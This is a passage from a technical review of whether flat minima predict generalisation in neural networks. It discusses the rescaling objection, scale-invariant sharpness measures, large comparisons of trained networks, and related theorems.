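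Local entropy still appears in recent research, though this mostly shows interest in the idea. Li and Zhang's Entropy-MCMC (2023) uses it to sample networks instead of training a single one. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (January 2025) uses Entropy-SGD, SAM, LPF-SGD and a related smoothing method as its four main examples of optimizers that seek flat regions. Its table of theoretical results lists a generalization bound for Entropy-SGD and none for SAM. This is misleading because Foret and colleagues proved a bound for SAM's objective, and the bound for Entropy-SGD relies on an assumption that rules out losses with several valleys.

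## Whether flatness predicts generalisation

SAM and LPF-SGD often lower test error, but this doesn't establish that flat minima generalise better, since both methods also change training in other ways. A more basic problem is that many settings of the weights can produce exactly the same network, and some of these settings are far sharper than others.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this problem for networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 cancels the change. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so training and test error stay the same. But the curvatures along first-layer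 weights become 100 times smaller, and those along second-layer weights become 100 times larger.

The smallest example has one ReLU and two positive weights, u and v, so an input of 1 gives an output of uv. If the only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every point with uv = 1 is a minimum, and its only nonzero curvature is u² + v². The curvature is 2 at u = v = 1 and 100.01 at u = 10, v = 0.1.

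A larger factor gives a larger curvature, without limit, so a network that generalizes well can sit at an arbitrarily sharp minimum. Dinh and colleagues found similar problems with other definitions of flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of low loss, but in such a network this region has infinite volume around every minimum. In the example, the points where uv is between 0.9 and 1.1 form an endless strip that narrows as u grows but has infinite area. Keskar and colleagues used the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, but rescaling can shrink a layer until the points within that distance include a network with the layer set to zero, which ignores its input.

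Local entropy avoids the infinite volume because it gives distant points little weight. But it normally uses Euclidean distance, so rescaling still changes its value. The table compares several measures at the two equivalent minima. With β = 1 and γ = 100, the neighborhood extends about 0.1 in each direction.

| Measure | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 2 | 100.01 |
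| Local-entropy penalty, β = 1, γ = 100 | 0.010 | 0.35 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 0.1 on each weight | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 10% of each weight | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Local entropy with Euclidean distance does not resolve the ambiguity, contrary to what Huang and Deng write, but it does favor one version of each network. Among the points with uv = 1, the penalty is smallest at u = v = 1, so an ideal optimizer of local entropy would move toward balanced weights.

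Ordinary training also limits how unbalanced the weights become. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so a run that starts with two small weights of similar size can't end at u = 10, v = 0.1. Rescaling therefore doesn't necessarily explain most of the measured differences in flatness between normally trained networks, but the claim that "flat minima generalize better" is still incomplete without a specified way to measure distance between weights.

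### Ways around the objection

Binary weights remove the rescaling problem, because a weight of +1 can't become 10. Pittorino and colleagues recommend them for theoretical work for this reason. Reordering the hidden units still gives an equivalent network, but it rearranges all the nearby solutions in the same way, so their number doesn't change. Neither rescaling nor reordering therefore undermines the results on dense regions in the binary perceptron, but those results don't settle how to measure flatness in a network with continuous weights.

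For continuous weights, one can fix the norms before measuring flatness. Bisla and colleagues rescaled the filters of each trained network to similar lengths and compensated elsewhere in the network, which changed the loss of a ResNet-18 by less than 0.1%. This gives each network one standard version, so rescaling it beforehand does not affect the measurement. But the standard is a convention, and a different one could change how two networks rank. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) concluded that some combination of norms and sharpness under random noise captured much of how networks generalize, but did not settle on one.

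Scaling the perturbation to each weight is a neater solution. If noise changes u and v by random percentages, it changes uv by the same percentage in every version of the network, as the last row of the table shows. This works for single units as well as whole layers, which matters because, according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling individual units can still change flatness measures, and the general problem is unsolved. Local energy uses scaled noise, so rescaling individual units doesn't change it. But it barely perturbs small weights and never moves a weight of zero, even if a small absolute change there would do damage. Entropy-SGD doesn't scale distances this way, so evidence from local energy supports flatness in general more than it supports Entropy-SGD's objective.

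The most thorough approach is to treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure flatness in the resulting space. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) did this for rescaling and found that flatter minima generalized better, including in some cases where ordinary weight space did not show this pattern. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) also accounted for the reordering of hidden units. Flatness still correlated with generalization across several modern networks, so rescaling alone does not explain the correlation. Flatter minima were also closer together, with only small barriers between them.

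Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, adds a theoretical argument for why flatness in the reduced space should help. Let S be the sum of the curvatures there, so that a larger S means a sharper minimum. The argument has three steps:

1. If SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near a minimum, then S ≤ 2B/η. Stable here means that one step doesn't increase the expected squared distance from the minimum.
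2. The average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input is at most a constant times S. A flat minimum therefore gives a function that changes slowly around the training examples.
3. If new inputs tend to fall close to training inputs, such a function makes similar predictions on both.

With a batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on S is 100. Miyagawa checked the first step on a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it held for all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate.

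The theorems assume a squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. The constant in the second step depends on the size of the first layer's weights and on a further assumption about how gradients in the two spaces compare, so a small S guarantees little if the constant is large. One also has to choose how to measure distance in the reduced space. Dinh and colleagues' more general point still applies, that a smooth change of coordinates can change which of two minima is flatter without changing the networks. Removing symmetries handles only the changes that a network's own structure allows.

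Even with fixed coordinates, researchers don't agree on what flatness is. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) gives the example of the loss b² + a²b⁴. Its minima are the points with b = 0, and they all have the same largest curvature, 2. But away from b = 0, the loss rises faster when a is further from 0. Josz defines flatness by the largest change in loss nearby, which makes a = b = 0 the only flat minimum. The definition also applies to ReLU networks at minima where the curvature doesn't exist. For products of matrices, where the same rescaling is possible, it favors factors of equal size, much as local entropy favors u = v.

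### Large comparisons of trained networks

Imperfect measures of flatness may still predict which networks generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 candidate measures on over 10,000 image networks. The main set was 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and dropout, with three values each. They stopped training each network when its loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in how well the networks fit the data couldn't explain the results. To address the rescaling objection, they merged batch normalization, which standardizes the inputs to each unit, into the neighboring weights before measuring sharpness.

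They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap, the difference between test and training error. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A measure can get a good τ by reflecting a single influential setting, and one that reflected only depth would score 0.36. They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differed in just one setting, then averaged over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets only 0.11 by this score.

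| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case perturbation, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case perturbation, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Random perturbation, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Random perturbation, unscaled | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

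The best measure ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly, and it was the only one of the four perturbation measures with a positive correlation for every setting. This is good evidence that sharpness helps predict generalisation. The improvement from scaling the worst-case perturbation suggests that the rescaling problem matters in practice.

The result for random perturbations is often overstated. The scaled version, which is the closest to local energy, did no better than the path norm, a measure that adds up the strength of all routes through the network without perturbing anything. It also tended to rank networks that differed only in dropout in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues note that they tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often couldn't reach the required loss.

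Bisla and colleagues ran a similar comparison to choose a measure for LPF-SGD. They trained 2,916 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, covering 972 combinations of seven settings with three random starts each. The average loss under Gaussian noise predicted the generalization gap best, with an overall correlation of 0.606, compared with 0.538 for the sum of the curvatures and 0.415 for the largest curvature.

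Worst-case sharpness, which did so well in the earlier study, scored only 0.383. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Bisla and colleagues searched for the worst case along a single gradient direction and didn't scale the perturbation to each weight. But it is hard to conclude from these studies whether the average or the worst case is the better measure.

The Gaussian measure's success also varied a lot between settings. It ranked networks that differed only in batch size almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996), but among networks that differed only in width the correlation was −0.762, so the networks it rated as sharper usually generalised better. Bisla and colleagues suggest that a wider network can outperform a narrower one despite being sharper. The measure itself may explain part of the result, because it adds noise of the same size to every weight, and after balancing,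 a filter with more weights has smaller ones. A filter with 576 weights gets noise of total length 0.24, compared with 0.17 for one with 288, although both filters have about the same length. The larger filter therefore gets more noise relative to its weights. Either way, the measure is a poor guide for comparing networks of different sizes.

### Why the local-entropy measure came last

In the same study, the measure based on local entropy had the lowest overall correlation of all. That measure was the size of local entropy's gradient, which is γ times the distance between w and the average of the low-loss settings around it. Bisla and colleagues used it because they considered local entropy itself too computationally demanding to calculate, so the result is weaker evidence against Entropy-SGD than it first appears.

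This is a poor measure of width. At the bottom of a symmetric valley, the average coincides with w, so the gradient is zero however sharp the valley is. Away from the bottom, a sharp valley can appear flatter than a wide one. Suppose training stops at a loss 0.01 above the bottom of a one-dimensional valley, and β = γ = 1. If the curvature is 1, the weight is 0.14 from the bottom and the gradient is 0.071. If the curvature is 1,000, the weight is 0.0045 away and the gradient is about 0.0045. By this measure, the sharp valley is about 16 times flatter. Estimating the average from a short run of noisy steps adds further error.

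The value of local entropy would probably have done much better, because in one range of settings it is almost the same as the winning Gaussian measure. That measure used noise of 0.01 per weight, a size chosen to raise the loss by about 0.1. For such small rises, averaging the loss, as the Gaussian measure does, gives nearly the same result as averaging exp(−loss) and converting back, as local entropy does at β = 1. For example, losses of 0.05 and 0.15 give 0.1 by the first method and 0.0988 by the second. Local entropy at β = 1 and γ = 10,000 should therefore rank most of these networks in nearly the same order as the Gaussian measure.

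Using the gradient seems enough to explain the bad result, so the result is weak evidence about local entropy itself. But this argument covers only very small neighborhoods. For larger ones, the most direct evidence is still the ranking of training methods on the small committee machine, where belief propagation could estimate the value of local entropy.

### Sharper networks that do better

The most direct recent challenge comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained several kinds of image network with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, then compared the networks' sharpness using two measures that layer-wise rescaling can't change and a third based on random perturbations. The regularised networks, including many trained with SAM, were often sharper than the plain ones. Yet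 they usually had lower test error, handled corrupted images better and gave more reliable confidence estimates.

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a good solution to a hard problem may need to be sharp. In a simple two-class problem, they moved the boundary between the classes closer to the data. The networks could still classify new points perfectly, but their minima became sharper. This fits the perceptron calculations, in which a pattern close to the decision threshold limits how far the weights can move.

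The image results are harder to interpret because the methods may differ in how confident they make the network, and cross-entropy flattens as confidence grows. With two labels and a score of s for the correct one, the curvature of the loss with respect to s is 0.045 at s = 3 and 0.000045 at s = 10. Multiplying by s², which is roughly what a scale-invariant measure would do, still leaves a drop from 0.41 to 0.0045. A network that has memorized its training data with high confidence can therefore look flatter than one that augmentation has kept less certain, which could explain some of the findings.

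This explanation supports part of the function-centric account, since both imply that one can't compare sharpness across different training conditions. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps within the unregularized group, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one group can vanish or reverse when the groups are combined. Flatness may therefore be useful for choosing between similar training runs but misleading for choosing between training methods, which is what people usually want to use it for.

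An intervention provides some evidence on the other side. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe 2025 work by Han and colleagues on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. When Han and colleagues prevented training from reducing a measure of sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling, the network had trouble getting past memorization. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the intervention could also have interfered with learning in other ways.

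### Theorems for particular models

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, ask how much of the flat-minimum claim still holds once rescaling is accounted for. They study two-layer networks that fit their training data exactly, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. They measure sharpness as the sum of the curvatures after the rescaling that makes this sum smallest. In the two-weight example, this measure is 2 at every point with uv = 1.

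Their first main result concerns networks whose hidden units point almost entirely away from the directions that matter. These networks fit the training data but fail on new data. For ReLUs, even the best rescaling leaves their sharpness at least about √n times the theoretical minimum, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. With 500 examples, √n is about 22. Rescaling can therefore make any good solution arbitrarily sharp, but it can't make these bad solutions as flat as the best ones.

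The second result is that the flattest solutions do generalize, with an error on new data that shrinks as n grows. The theorem assumes that the labels contain very little noise and that another two-layer network can reproduce the underlying rule almost exactly. With 500 examples and 1,000 hidden units, the noise must be less than about 0.0014 times the size of the signal, again ignoring constants. The theorem also applies only to solutions within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness, so it doesn't imply that the flatter of two ordinary solutions generalizes better.

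The conclusion doesn't hold for all data, either. Vardhan and colleagues discuss two constructions, by Wen and colleagues (2023) and Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. Both use inputs that take only two values in each position, and the second also uses specially designed loss functions. With normally distributed inputs and enough examples, the coincidences these constructions need almost never happen. That makes them less worrying in practice, but real images and text aren't normally distributed, so neither set of assumptions clearly applies to them.

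Huang and Deng defend the flat-minimum account with a different argument, based on how training behaves. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η tends to move into sharper regions until the largest curvature reaches about 2/η, which is 20 at η = 0.1. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and leaves the weight farther from it than before. Small random batches usually keep the curvature below the limit. Their noise is also strongest in steep directions, which helps SGD leave sharp valleys, although some kinds of label noise can make it favour sharp valleys instead.

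This is a reasonable case that SGD favours flat minima, and the first step of Miyagawa's argument supports it. But the case doesn't show that those minima generalise because they are flat. Huang and Deng rely on PAC-Bayes bounds to make that connection, though flatness alone doesn't make those bounds small. Theorems that do connect flatness with low test error need assumptions about both the data and the loss landscape.
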